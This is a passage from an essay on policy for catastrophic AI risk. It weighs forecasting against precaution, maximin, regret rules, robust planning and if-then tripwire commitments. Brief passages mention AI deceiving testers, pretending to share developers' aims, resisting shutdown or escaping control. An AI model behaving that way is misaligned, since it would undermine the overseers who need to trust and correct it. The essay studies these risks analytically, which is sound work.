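Or he may treat a danger as zero until someone proves it. Alexander compares this to the start of the covid pandemic, when, he says, doctors reassured people that there was no evidence that the virus spread between humans. There was also no evidence that it didn't, because nobody had studied the question.

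Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't support a low number, but it doesn't support a high one either. He makes a mistake when he says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it a 50% chance. Suppose bloxors could be greeblic or either of two other things. The same reasoning would then give each possibility a one-third chance. The 50% comes from dividing the possibilities into two, just as the 1% came from dividing them into a hundred. Alexander says he reached his 33% by thinking about the question a lot, but he doesn't give the reasoning in this post, so a reader who accepts everything he says about Cowen still has no more reason to believe 33% than 3%.

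Alexander also doesn't address Cowen's claim that staying put isn't an option. The two exchanged further replies, and *Open Thread 270* on Alexander's blog mentions that they disagreed partly about whether he had misunderstood Cowen. Cowen's complaint is fair on this point. Someone can think that AI may well be dangerous and still go ahead because stopping looks worse, or impossible. They wouldn't be committing the fallacy, but they would need some estimate of what would happen if people tried to stop.

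Uncertainty sometimes lowers an estimate of risk. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* discusses two satellites that seem to be heading straight for each other. If the tracking data are precise, a collision looks likely. If the data are poor, the satellites could pass each other at almost any distance, and most of those distances are misses, so the calculated risk is lower. Suppose they collide if they pass within 10 metres on either side. With a tracking error of up to 100 metres either way, and every distance equally likely, the chance of a collision is 20 in 200, or 10%. With an error of up to 10 kilometres, it is 20 in 20,000, or 0.1%. This is called probability dilution, and critics find it absurd because it seems to imply that worse data make satellites safer.

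The arithmetic is sound, but it works only because a collision is one narrow outcome among many. For a plane, the narrow outcome is a safe landing, since most ways of reaching the ground kill the passengers, so the less the passengers know about the pilot, the more worried they should be. Cowen treats extinction by AI as a narrow outcome, like a satellite collision, while people who fear AI think survival is the narrow outcome. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* argues that to believe P(doom) is high, someone only has to be convinced that extinction is the default result of mishandling superhuman AI, and that humanity isn't prepared. It gives the example of someone in charge of a company's software security who thinks the system is almost certainly insecure. That person would not be comforted to hear "you don't completely understand the system, so you might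 be wrong". Cowen and Alexander seem to disagree mainly about which outcome is the narrow one, and to settle that they would have to argue about what powerful AI systems are likely to do, rather than about uncertainty in general.

The same post cites people who gave a roughly 90% chance in February 2020 that covid would be a disaster. They were right although the virus was new, so novelty alone doesn't rule out a confident forecast. But they had early case counts and a long history of epidemics, and nobody has equally good evidence about superintelligence.

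Alexander asked for a specific case for a low estimate of the risk, and one blogger attempted one in *AI risks* (2023). The blogger distinguishes things that are dangerous when left alone, such as hippos and smallpox, from things that are dangerous only when misused, such as knives. Computers had become enormously better at chess and conversation, but none had asked its owner not to shut it down, so the blogger concluded that AI was still a very sharp knife. This is a real reason for a low estimate, and new evidence could overturn it.

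The blogger's record of harmless computers may support only limited conclusions, though. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander imagines a doctor who warns a patient not to take 100 milligrams of an experimental drug. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor now knows that this patient can tolerate 100 milligrams, but has learned much less about what a larger dose would do. The record also ends in March 2023, so anyone who relies on it now has to look at how later systems have behaved.

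### How precise a forecast has to be

A decision can need much less than a precise forecast. Suppose that a precaution costs 1, that a catastrophe would cost 1,000, and that the precaution cuts this loss by a fifth. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the precaution saves 200p on average. It pays when 200p is more than 1, which means when p is above 1/200, or 0.5%. In general,

threshold = cost of precaution ÷ (cost of catastrophe × share of loss prevented).

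| Probability of catastrophe | Average cost without the precaution | Average cost with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.8 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 5 |
| 1% | 10 | 9 |
| 10% | 100 | 81 |
| 50% | 500 | 401 |

Forecasters whose estimates run from 1% to 50% should all take this precaution, and making them settle their differences first would waste time. If their estimates instead ran from 0.1% to 10%, they would be much closer together in percentage points, but they should disagree about what to do because some estimates would fall below the 0.5% threshold and others above it. So before asking for a better forecast, a government should check whether one could change its decision.

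Disagreement about P(doom) matters mostly for decisions about expensive measures. Estimates from 2026 ranged from just over 10% (Hubinger) to more than 50% (Soares), but the gap doesn't affect whether to take the cheap precaution. Suppose that a long halt to AI development would also prevent a fifth of the loss but would cost 60. The threshold would then rise to 30%, so the halt would be justified on Soares's estimate but not on Hubinger's.

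Sometimes a halt can be ruled out without estimating how likely catastrophe is. Cowen thinks that a halt would give up immense benefits and that other countries would carry on. If the lost benefits were worth 100 and a halt would prevent only a twentieth of the loss from catastrophe, or 50, the threshold would be 100/50, or 200%. No probability is that high, so the halt would be a mistake even if catastrophe were otherwise certain. This is probably the best case for Cowen's conclusion, but it still needs a prediction about what other countries would do. Someone who expected them to join a treaty would get a very different threshold.

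The same arithmetic explains why Cowen and Alexander are closer on some policies than their quarrel suggests. Cowen supports work on alignment and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. A small grant can be worthwhile even if catastrophe is unlikely. The AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, tried to build on this kind of agreement. He thought that "shut it all down" and "just go for it" were both untenable, and compared them to calls for permanent lockdown or no restrictions during the covid pandemic. In his account, the policy that worked was to produce vaccines as fast as possible and rely on masks and voluntary distancing in the meantime. He proposed a similar crash programme for alignment. Almost any forecast would justify starting one, but deciding how much to spend on it is harder, because the answer would again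 depend on whether the risk was 1% or 50%.

The example takes the costs as given, which makes it simpler than any real decision. If a catastrophe cost a billion instead of 1,000, nearly every precaution would pass the test, including those that look useless and have only a tiny chance of helping. This is a good reason to be careful with very large stakes. The low threshold also doesn't protect against a forecaster who estimates the risk at 1% when the estimate should have been 0.01%.

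### The risk with a policy and the risk without it

The share of the loss that a precaution prevents is easy to write down and hard to find out. To estimate it, someone has to compare the risk with the precaution and the risk without it. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if a government adopts a policy and 40% if it doesn't, and that the government has a 25% chance of adopting it. The overall forecast is

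0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 40% = 32.5%.

A newspaper would probably report the 32.5%, but that number doesn't help the minister decide whether to adopt the policy. She needs to know that the risk is 10% with the policy and 40% without it. Another forecaster might think the policy useless and put the risk at 32.5% either way. Both forecasters would give the newspaper the same figure, but the first would advise the minister to adopt the policy and the second would advise her against it.

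The overall figure is useful to people who have no say in the policy and must live with the result. For example, Soares's decision not to save for retirement depends on it.

Even an estimate of the risk if a policy is adopted can mislead. Governments might adopt a strict policy only after a frightening accident. The policy would then be in place only when the danger was greatest, and someone who looked only at those situations could find a risk above 40% even though the policy helped. Similarly, people in hospital are more likely to die than people at home, mostly because they were ill before they arrived. The minister needs to know how adopting the policy would change the risk, and she can't infer that from how dangerous the world usually is when governments have adopted it.

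One largely correct reply to the charge that predictions close off the future is that the best-known warning, Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional and so leaves open the choice of whether to build the AI.

But the warning is only part of what a decision-maker needs. A minister can't ensure by herself that nobody builds superintelligence. She can sign a treaty, but to decide whether to, she needs to know how much it would lower the chance that somebody does. Suppose again that superintelligence would be 90% likely to kill everyone and that companies are 60% likely to build it, so that the risk without a treaty is 54%. A treaty that lowers the chance of building it to 30% reduces the risk to 27%. If other governments cheat and the treaty lowers that chance only to 55%, the risk is still 49.5%. The treaty reduces the risk six times as much in the first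 case as in the second, even if Yudkowsky and Soares are entirely right about the danger in both.

Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds superintelligent AI, everyone dies. On their view, a single company can't prevent this by stopping if its rivals carry on. An executive could accept nearly all of this and still keep building, hoping that the warning is slightly too strong and that his own team would be more careful than the rest. The warning works much better as advice to governments, which could in principle stop every company at once.

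People can still choose whether to build superintelligence, but the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rules out building it and surviving. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares limit the claim to systems made with roughly today's methods and understanding, so a breakthrough in alignment could make that option available again. Anyone who thinks a careful company could already build superintelligence safely will reject the conditional claim.

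### Hazards in place of overall forecasts

The philosopher Seth Lazar agrees that people have to look ahead, but he thinks they can do it without forecasting how everything will turn out. His essay *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025) defends looking for a technology's ethical problems early enough to change the technology. Critics said twenty years ago that speculation about nanotechnology fed the hype and distracted from present harms, and they now say the same about AI. Lazar's main answer is that waiting for harm to appear is a poor plan, because some technologies can do serious harm before anyone has worked out a remedy.

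He thinks that anticipation matters most under four conditions:

1. Technical progress is rapid.
2. The gap between a discovery and its use throughout society could be small.
3. The best and worst possible outcomes are far apart.
4. People have levers with which they could influence the outcome in advance.

Rapid progress and quick deployment make waiting harmful. A wide range of outcomes corresponds to the large loss in the threshold example, and a lever corresponds to the precaution that works. None of the four conditions depends on how likely the worst outcome is, so Lazar can say that AI calls for foresight without giving a P(doom).

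Lazar thinks AI meets all four conditions, though he admits that the one about deployment is contentious. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that new technologies often take a long time to become products. Lazar replies that AI companies own or finance much of the software that every part of society relies on, and can send a new model to billions of people as an update. By 2010, he says, a research result on predicting clicks could go from a conference to 700 million Facebook users within months. The example shows how quickly a company can change its own product, but it is less convincing about hospitals and courts, which have to change how people work before a new model makes much difference. He is more persuasive about levers. Ethicists who worry about cloning can do little more than advise scientists to proceed or stop, whereas the designers of an AI system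 can change how it behaves.

Lazar's main example of success is the research on discrimination by algorithms. Researchers showed that machine-learning systems used carelessly in decisions about people would treat disadvantaged minorities unfairly. They proposed ways to reduce the bias and argued against using systems that nobody could fix. Lazar says the harm so far has been less severe than a reader of that research might have feared, and he credits the researchers for this.

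He may be right, but he doesn't show what would have happened without them. The harm might have stayed small anyway, because companies used fewer of these systems than expected or because the early papers exaggerated. These researchers could also run a biased system and count its errors for each group of people, which gave them evidence of the problem before most of the harm occurred. People who warn of extinction can't do the same, because nobody can yet run a superintelligence. The example is therefore good support for anticipating the effects of systems like today's, but much weaker support for anticipating anything further off.

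Lazar himself draws roughly this boundary, which he calls the "technological horizon". The horizon contains the possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they know now about AI systems and the society that will use them. He deliberately limits how much either can change in the worlds he considers. If society can change in any way, the uncertainty becomes unmanageable. If researchers imagine a system unrelated to existing ones, almost anything could be true of it, and they could influence it only by shutting down all AI research.

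Lazar wants people to identify hazards and opportunities inside the horizon rather than make "all-things-considered predictions". A hazard here is a feature of a system that makes a bad outcome more likely in a particular setting, but not certain. His example is AI agents. A few large platform companies dominate the economy in which these agents will work, so he expects the agents to concentrate power further. He concludes that designers and regulators should know about this tendency and work against it, not that the world is heading for rule by platforms. Looking for hazards and opportunities is meant to find places where people can intervene, which answers Andersson's complaint that foresight rarely shows people which trends they can change.

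Lazar's method is a sensible way to look for problems, but it can't rank them. A hazard that raises the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.2% and one that raises it from 10% to 40% both make a bad outcome more likely. A company that can deal with only one needs to know which raises the risk more. Saying that a feature makes an outcome more likely is also a prediction, though a modest one. The method therefore reduces the forecasting a decision needs, but some is still necessary when precautions compete for money or time.

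Lazar also claims that projections of the form "if systems gain this ability, then these consequences follow" cannot plausibly contribute to hype. Nordmann's work gives a reason to doubt this, since readers and headline writers often drop the "if". A company that announces what its next model could do to the economy if it succeeds is also still advertising the model.

His sharpest criticism is that much of the theory of existential risk from AI is explicitly deterministic. He says some of its proponents are sure that superintelligence will end human life unless someone makes a profound discovery first, and think they need to know nothing about the world in which it will arrive. This fairly describes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, at least on what happens once superintelligence is built, but not more careful work such as Carlsmith's report.

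Determinism of this limited kind isn't always a mistake. An engineer can say that a reactor will melt down if its cooling fails without knowing the country's energy policy. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar claim about superintelligence, that it would be so much more capable than people that laws and institutions wouldn't matter. The claim needs a lot of evidence and may be false. But to answer it, critics have to describe how laws or institutions could restrain such a system, not just observe that society usually shapes the effects of technology.

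Lazar then asks whether his method can cope with transformative AI, meaning AI that rapidly and radically changes almost every sector of society and whose unprecedented abilities are hard to anticipate in detail. He suspects that transformative AI falls within the horizon, though he expects many readers to say that his method can't cope with it, and he agrees that looking beyond the horizon is probably a bad strategy in general. He sees a non-trivial chance that transformative AI will arrive in the next decade. If it does, he thinks it will probably have much in common with existing systems. Today's leading companies will probably build it, so people can influence it now, and the world is stable enough that it should still look broadly familiar then. He presents this as a matter for debate, and says that people who expect a very different kind of system or world should reject his conclusion.

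He suggests three ways to proceed, from cautious to ambitious. Researchers can look for what is missing from a company's own vision of the future. For instance, a laboratory that aims to build safe superintelligence should be able to explain how a democracy would control it, because even a safe system could take decisions away from citizens. They can also look for assumptions that transformative AI would undermine, such as the rough equality of abilities that much political theory depends on. A software agent that could copy itself or merge with another would fit badly into institutions designed for people. The most ambitious researchers could try to work out a political theory for the new world, provided they explain step by step how society would get there.

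Similarity of design is a poor guide to what a future AI system will be able to do. Lazar illustrates the likeness between present and future systems with two language models, OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 and R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. Their architectures are similar, but someone who fully understood GPT-2 in 2019 could hardly have predicted how R1 would reason through difficult problems. Lazar himself says that such reasoning models greatly reduced two limitations that had seemed built into language models.

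The assumption of a stable society is a bigger problem. Transformative AI, by definition, changes almost every part of society, so the stable society that Lazar's method assumes would last only until the technology arrived. He acknowledges this and says that for the most ambitious kind of work, holding everything else constant would be the greater risk. But dropping that assumption removes one of the two constraints that limited his speculation. His method looks most useful for decisions that companies and governments must make before transformative AI exists, such as who will be able to switch a system off, and least useful for judging how likely humanity is to survive afterwards.

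## The case for acting without predicting

A household can store water, torches and tinned food without knowing whether the next emergency will be a flood or a power cut. Some people think societies can deal with AI similarly, by preparing for trouble, holding to principles, or agreeing in advance how to respond to warning signs. Most of their methods come from environmental law, decision theory and water planning, where people often have to act before they can agree on probabilities. These methods need less forecasting than calculating expected loss does, but each still needs some, often in places that are easy to miss.

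### Preparation and just causes

In *Prophecy*, Véliz (2026) argues that a free and robust society needs better preparation, not more prediction. When McBrien and colleagues quoted the book's line "prepare, don't predict" and asked her why people couldn't do both, she said they should. She counts predicting how molecules will interact among the best uses of AI she knows, because it saves scientists thousands of hours and they then test the promising molecules in a laboratory. Her view is therefore less strict than the slogan, since she accepts predictions that people go on to test. She worries about predictions that decide what happens to a person, such as whether he gets bail, because he can't argue with them as he could with evidence.

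A cupboard of tins is a poor model for preparing for extinction, because it helps only in the aftermath, when nobody would be left to open it. Preparing for extinction means preventing it or being able to stop it early, and both require a rough idea of how it would happen. General preparation is more feasible for permanent disempowerment. For example, a country could keep enough trained staff to run its courts and power stations without AI. But it would still be preparing for a particular danger, and would spend the money differently if it feared something else.

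Véliz also thinks that people should fight for justice even with a 1% chance of winning, and points out that many economists once thought it impossible to abolish slavery. Her example is British legal insurance, which she says covers a case only if the client has a 51% chance of winning. Suppose a landlord cheats 100 tenants, each of whom would have a 40% chance in court. If they all sued, he could expect to lose 40 cases. If none can sue without insurance, he loses none, and he can work this out in advance.

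She was talking about law and justice, not AI, but a campaigner for an international halt to AI development might well borrow the argument. The campaigner could use it to answer people who say that a halt will never happen, but not people who say that a halt is unnecessary, because the 1% is the chance that the campaign succeeds, not the chance of catastrophe. Slavery was wrong whatever happened next, but in this campaigner's view, training an AI model wrongs people because it exposes them to a serious danger, so the campaigner has to show that the danger is serious.

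An appeal to rights doesn't remove the difficulty, because a rule that no company may impose any risk of death on people who haven't agreed to it would also forbid driving. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, acknowledge that ethical theories based on rights tend to prohibit all risks. To allow driving and forbid superintelligence, a theory has to distinguish between the sizes of the two risks. Another problem is that Véliz's historical examples are long shots that succeeded, which people remember better than the ones that failed. A campaigner with time for only one cause still has to ask where her effort would do the most good.

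### Precaution and its side effects

Regulators were slow to act on asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease, and by the time somebody had, it was too late to prevent much of the damage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives this as one motive for the precautionary principle, which comes in weak and strong versions. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote in 1998, goes further by requiring precautions against threats of harm and putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

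The Rio version defeats the argument that governments should wait because nobody has proved that AI is dangerous, but it doesn't settle what they should do instead. A measure is cost-effective only if it reduces the danger enough to justify its cost, so officials still have to estimate its effect. The Wingspread version would require a company to show that its next model was safe before building it. Since nobody currently knows how to prove that about a very capable model, this requirement would amount to a ban on such models.

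In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the principle forbids everything, including doing nothing. A ban on a new drug protects people from its side effects but leaves them exposed to the disease. If AI could help to cure cancer, stopping AI would also threaten health, and the people who wanted to stop it would have to prove that stopping was safe. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people ignore some of the risks. They feel a loss more keenly than a benefit they never receive, and they fear unfamiliar dangers more than familiar ones. He adds that interested parties exploit this, as when European farmers appeal to precaution against American competitors who use genetically modified crops. A large AI company could support strict licensing for the same reason, if its smaller rivals couldn't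 afford to comply.

This objection is strong against Wingspread but weak against Rio, and Sunstein himself says it can make sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of disaster. The risks on both sides also need not be equal. Delaying a cure by five years could lead to millions of deaths, but the survivors could still change the policy, which would be impossible after extinction.

Sunstein (2006) uses this difference in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, which proposes that when regulators don't know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. A financial option is the right, but not the duty, to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. For AI, a government could pay now for the ability to stop development, for instance by keeping a register of large computing centres, training inspectors and drafting a treaty. It would use that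 ability only if the danger came to look real. This suits people who want to keep the future open in the political sense, since it adds to the choices available later. But the option is worth its price only if a warning comes before the harm and leaves time to act. Someone who expects AI to improve in a sudden jump, rather than slowly, may doubt that there will be such a warning.

### Judging by the worst case

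Sometimes people can't give a probability but can agree on a range. The essay *‘We simply do not know’* describes a regulation that would cost $100 million and bring benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The government should go ahead, because the benefits exceed the cost anywhere in that range. Similarly, if a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk of catastrophe is above 0.5%, people can justify it by agreeing that the risk is at least 1%. The decision is harder when the possible harms run from nothing to extinction, the possible benefits are also vast, and nobody can assign probabilities to any of these outcomes.

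One proposal for such cases is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. People using it need only rank the outcomes, without assigning probabilities. The encyclopedia shows why this is a bad rule for general use. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6, and the other yields either 15 or 5. Someone using maximin would pick the first because 6 is more than 5. But if the better result had a 99% chance in each case, the first option would yield 6.99 on average and the second 14.9.

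The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable when four conditions hold:

1. People cannot know the probabilities, or can estimate them only very insecurely.
2. They care relatively little about anything they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

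In his example, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist, and nobody knows the odds. Choosing B makes sense, because an extra $50 isn't worth the chance of being shot.

Extinction by AI clearly meets the third condition, and many people would say that it meets the first. The second is harder to meet. *‘We simply do not know’* points out that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. The condition may hold for a rule that companies must protect their models from thieves, since this costs little, but it is much harder to defend for a permanent ban. The same essay considers the complaint that the second condition makes maximin trivial, because nobody needs a special rule to justify spending a dollar to remove a potential catastrophe. That seems a little unfair, as governments do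 neglect cheap precautions while they wait for proof. But the complaint does show that maximin helps least with the expensive measures that people argue about.

The encyclopedia describes how Aldred (2013) extends the rule by reading the second condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. On that reading, the rule might justify a ban no matter what we lost by it. But a person dying of a disease that AI could have cured might reasonably object that she would lose everything under a ban as well as in a catastrophe. And if nobody knows the odds, it's unclear why only the bad extreme should count. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, notes that new technology also offers "miracles", huge benefits with a low or unknown probability, and that these may be a mirror image of the worst cases.

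*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two reasons for favouring worst-case rules. One is that when people can't assign sharp probabilities, they should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The other is that bad outcomes deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are known. Someone with the first reason has grounds to want better forecasts, because a reliable estimate that the chance of catastrophe is 0.001% would let her relax. Someone with the second might stay cautious even then. Precautionary opposition to AI could rest on either reason.

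### How plausible a threat has to be

Gardiner's fourth condition reintroduces the need for prediction. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, writes that all scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree on some such condition, since otherwise any invented catastrophe would justify precautions. His example is the conspiracy theory that 5G phone networks will ruin people's health. Defenders of precaution often say that they need less evidence when the harm is worse, and a believer in the 5G theory could imagine a harm of any size. Hopster replies that a threat must first meet a minimum standard of evidence, and that the size of the harm reduces the further evidence required only after it has met that standard.

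He acknowledges that this leaves a puzzle, because people are supposed to use the principle when they can't calculate probabilities, yet they must still decide which possibilities are real. The encyclopedia reports David Resnik's answer, which is to require scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, such as its coherence with existing knowledge, analogy and precedent. Extinction by AI only partly meets these standards. It conflicts with no known science, but the analogies are disputed and there is no precedent. Still, it would be odd to class it with the 5G theory, because some of the people who build AI systems take it seriously and can describe how it might happen.

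A loose standard has drawbacks. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good case for his principle, and the political theorist Jon Elster said much the same of nuclear power in 1983. *‘We simply do not know’* remarks that both examples now look badly out of date. Both men thought the threats credible enough to count. If they were wrong, they misjudged the future, and the rule itself did not help them make that judgement.

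Maximin also assumes that the cautious option is safe. Steigleder and colleagues argue that this is why Rawls's reasoning doesn't carry over to climate policy. In Rawls's thought experiment, one person chooses once between two well-defined options, one of which has an acceptable worst outcome. No single person or body decides climate policy. A government that adopts an ambitious policy might lose the next election to a party that does nothing, or drive polluting industries abroad. A country that stopped AI development would face the same problem if its researchers moved elsewhere, so stopping doesn't guarantee an acceptable outcome.

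### Minimax regret

The encyclopedia uses an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson to show how badly maximin handles a precaution that may fail. A lake is dying, and nobody fully understands why. Adding iron acetate might save it but would somewhat harm the animals that drink there. The lake's death has a value of −12 and the harm to the animals −5. If the treatment works, adding it leads to −5 and doing nothing to −12. If the lake would recover anyway, the values are −5 and 0. If the lake will die either way, they are −17 and −12. Under maximin, people should do nothing, because the worst outcome of doing nothing (−12) is better than the worst outcome of adding the treatment (−17).

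Applied to AI, the same reasoning implies that a government should not fund safety research. In the worst case everyone dies either way, and funding the research makes that outcome slightly worse because the money is also lost. Hansson accepts that leaving the lake alone is the precautionary choice, but few people who want precautions against AI would say the same of leaving safety research unfunded.

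Minimax regret avoids it. An option's regret is the difference between its result and the best result people could have had in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. For the lake, adding the treatment could lead to a regret as high as 5, and doing nothing to a regret as high as 7, so people following the rule would add the treatment.

The precaution that costs 1 and cuts a loss of 1,000 by a fifth gives these results:

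| What happens | Loss if people act | Loss if they don't | Regret of acting | Regret of not acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 801 | 1,000 | 0 | 199 |
| No catastrophe | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The precaution itself causes a loss of 300 | 301 | 0 | 301 | 0 |

With only the first two rows, acting risks a regret of 1 and not acting a regret of 199, so the regret rule favors acting. The third row, which might stand for a treaty that gives one government powers it then abuses, reverses that result because acting now risks a regret of 301. Maximin still favors acting, since the worst loss is 801 from acting and 1,000 from not acting. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) lists both rules among the conservative ones, so resolving to be cautious doesn't settle whether a government should act.

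The rule doesn't use probabilities, so the third row counts just as much at one in a million as at one in two. A supporter of the precaution could therefore add a fourth row, in which the same measure would have prevented a separate loss of 400. Not acting would then risk a regret of 399, and the rule would favour acting again. Whoever writes the list controls the result unless people can agree to leave some rows out. The obvious reason to leave a row out is that it's too unlikely, but judging that requires a rough forecast, which the rule was meant to make unnecessary.

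The rule also requires a measure of how bad each outcome is, whereas maximin requires only a ranking. If the loss from the catastrophe were 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, not acting would risk a regret of 199,999 and the third row would make no difference. People who can't agree on the probability of extinction are unlikely to find it much easier to agree on a number for how bad it would be.

Thinking about regret still has some merit. According to the encyclopedia, Chisholm and Clarke (1993) prefer it to maximin because it gives some weight to the benefits that people forgo. They recommend "dual purpose" policies, which do some good even if they fail at their main purpose. For AI, better computer security is an obvious candidate, since it would reduce ordinary crime even if no AI system ever tried to escape.

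### Plans that work in many futures

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, an American research institute, proposed a way of planning for people who can't agree on a forecast. Planners usually predict what will happen and then look for the best plan. Robust decision making begins with a plan and looks for the futures in which it would fail. It works roughly like this:

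1. The people involved list their goals, the measures they could take, and everything important that they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run a plan through a computer model many times, with a different combination of assumptions each time.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which the plan does badly.
4. They change the plan to deal with those conditions, often by adding a step to take if a warning sign appears, and test it again.

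The aim is to find a plan that does reasonably well across the plausible futures, even if another plan would do better in some of them. Analysts often measure this by regret, which is how far a plan falls short of the best available plan in each future, so they too have to decide which futures to include. But they can include thousands, and they can show people who disagree which assumption makes a plan fail.

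Climate adaptation offers some of the best evidence for this approach. In *Do We Need Better Predictions to Adapt to a Changing Climate?* (2009), Suraje Dessai, Mike Hulme, Lempert and Roger Pielke Jr. argued that we don't, because climate predictions will stay too uncertain to identify one best plan, and people can choose plans that don't depend on precise predictions. For *Assessing the robustness of adaptation decisions to climate change uncertainties* (2007), Dessai and Hulme had already tested the 25-year plan of the water company serving the east of England. They varied the assumptions one at a time, including future emissions and the choice of climate model. The region's water supply was sensitive to several of these assumptions, but the plan would still have worked.

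Dessai and Hulme explain that the plan was robust partly because the company intended to take useful measures, such as extending its water treatment works, and partly because it relied on a climate model that predicted drier conditions than the others. Starting from such a gloomy prediction comes close to Hans Jonas's rule of heeding the worse prognosis. Dessai and Hulme also noted that they changed one assumption at a time, so they had not tested combinations of extremes. The case shows that planners can do without an accurate forecast, but it leaves open whether they can do without one altogether.

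It's hard to see how anyone would run the second step for extinction by AI. A water planner has rainfall records, measurements of demand and a good understanding of how reservoirs fill. Nobody has a comparable model of how a licensing law would affect humanity's chance of survival, so analysts would have to guess the relationship, and every run would depend on that guess. The method is more promising for narrower questions, such as whether hospitals could keep working through a large cyberattack.

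People can also apply the idea without a computer by asking in which futures a measure would be useless. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of strong security around a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. Such security is useful against many different dangers. It would hinder criminals and foreign spies, and would plausibly help against dangers that nobody has thought of yet. It would do nothing about a company that misused its own model.

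### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimates of catastrophic risk as a basis for policy. They recommend resilience, which means acting now to improve society's ability to deal with unexpected developments later. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to limit powerful AI to a few organisations. They argue that nonproliferation makes everyone depend on those organisations never making a serious mistake, and keeps AI from defenders who could have used it to protect themselves.

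Some of the measures they suggest would help in almost any future. Governments could hire more technical experts, require companies to report accidents, and help defenders use AI to find flaws in software before attackers do. Someone with a P(doom) of 50% could support all of these, though she would probably think they were far from enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want to promote competition, including through open models, whose weights anyone can download. They concede that such measures would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. If no superintelligence is coming, open models spread power and give more people the means to defend themselves, but if one is coming, the danger is that nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. So besides considering resilience, a government deciding about open models has to judge which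 future is more likely, or at least how bad each mistake would be.

"AI as Normal Technology" says openly that calling AI a normal technology is partly a prediction that AI will remain a tool people can control and will spread through the economy over decades. It also advises governments to stay ready to change course if AI develops differently. That is sensible, but a government needs to know what would count as developing differently, and it's better to decide that before the evidence arrives.

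### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment fixes that decision in advance. As the Carnegie Endowment describes it, a company or regulator promises to require certain safeguards if an AI model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. The main example of such a capability, or "tripwire", is being able to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. A company with such a model could release only a version from which even a determined user would reliably fail to get that help, and would have to store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

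This is the best answer so far to the claim that decisions need an agreed forecast. Someone who thinks the capability is about to appear can sign the same promise as someone who thinks it's decades away, though the first will expect strict safeguards soon and the second will expect to pay for little more than testing. It also partly answers Véliz's complaint about predictions, because people can examine an existing model and argue about the results, but they can't yet check a prediction about 2036.

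Even so, choosing tripwires means guessing where the danger will come from. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes six possible future capabilities that could deserve preparation in advance. The Carnegie Endowment accepts that risks nobody has noticed may turn out to matter more, and that tripwire commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. Gradual disempowerment is a harm of the second kind, because if people hand over decisions to machines one at a time, no single decision looks like the moment to stop.

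The example tripwire also depends on a probability. A model crosses it if a novice would have a "substantial chance" of success with its help, for instance more than 10%. The novice might have a college education, $50,000 and six months. Nobody can test this directly, because that would involve making and releasing a real weapon, so testers give the model easier tasks and infer what would happen. If the model fails these tasks, they can be fairly confident that it is safe in this respect, but if it passes, they have to forecast what people could do with it.

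Safeguards also take time to build, so a company that waits until it reaches the tripwire may have nothing ready. The Carnegie Endowment therefore expects companies to predict when their models will reach the tripwire and to leave a margin for error. OpenAI's early policy required stronger security for models that had reached, or were forecast to reach, its "high" level of risk. Forecasting one company's products over a year or two is much easier than forecasting extinction, and the company can check and correct its forecasts.

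People may also stop believing that a tripwire signals danger once a model reaches it. The post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that somebody in 2020 might have promised to pause if AI showed deceptive behaviour or pretended to share its developers' aims. It claims that models have since done these things or come close, and concludes that companies should pause now. One could reply that people in 2020 were guessing which signs would be dangerous, and have since learned that a model can deceive a tester without threatening anyone. That may be true, but a company that wanted to carry on would say so either way. Publishing the tripwire beforehand, with reasons, at least lets outsiders see when the company moves it.

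### What moved the companies in 2026

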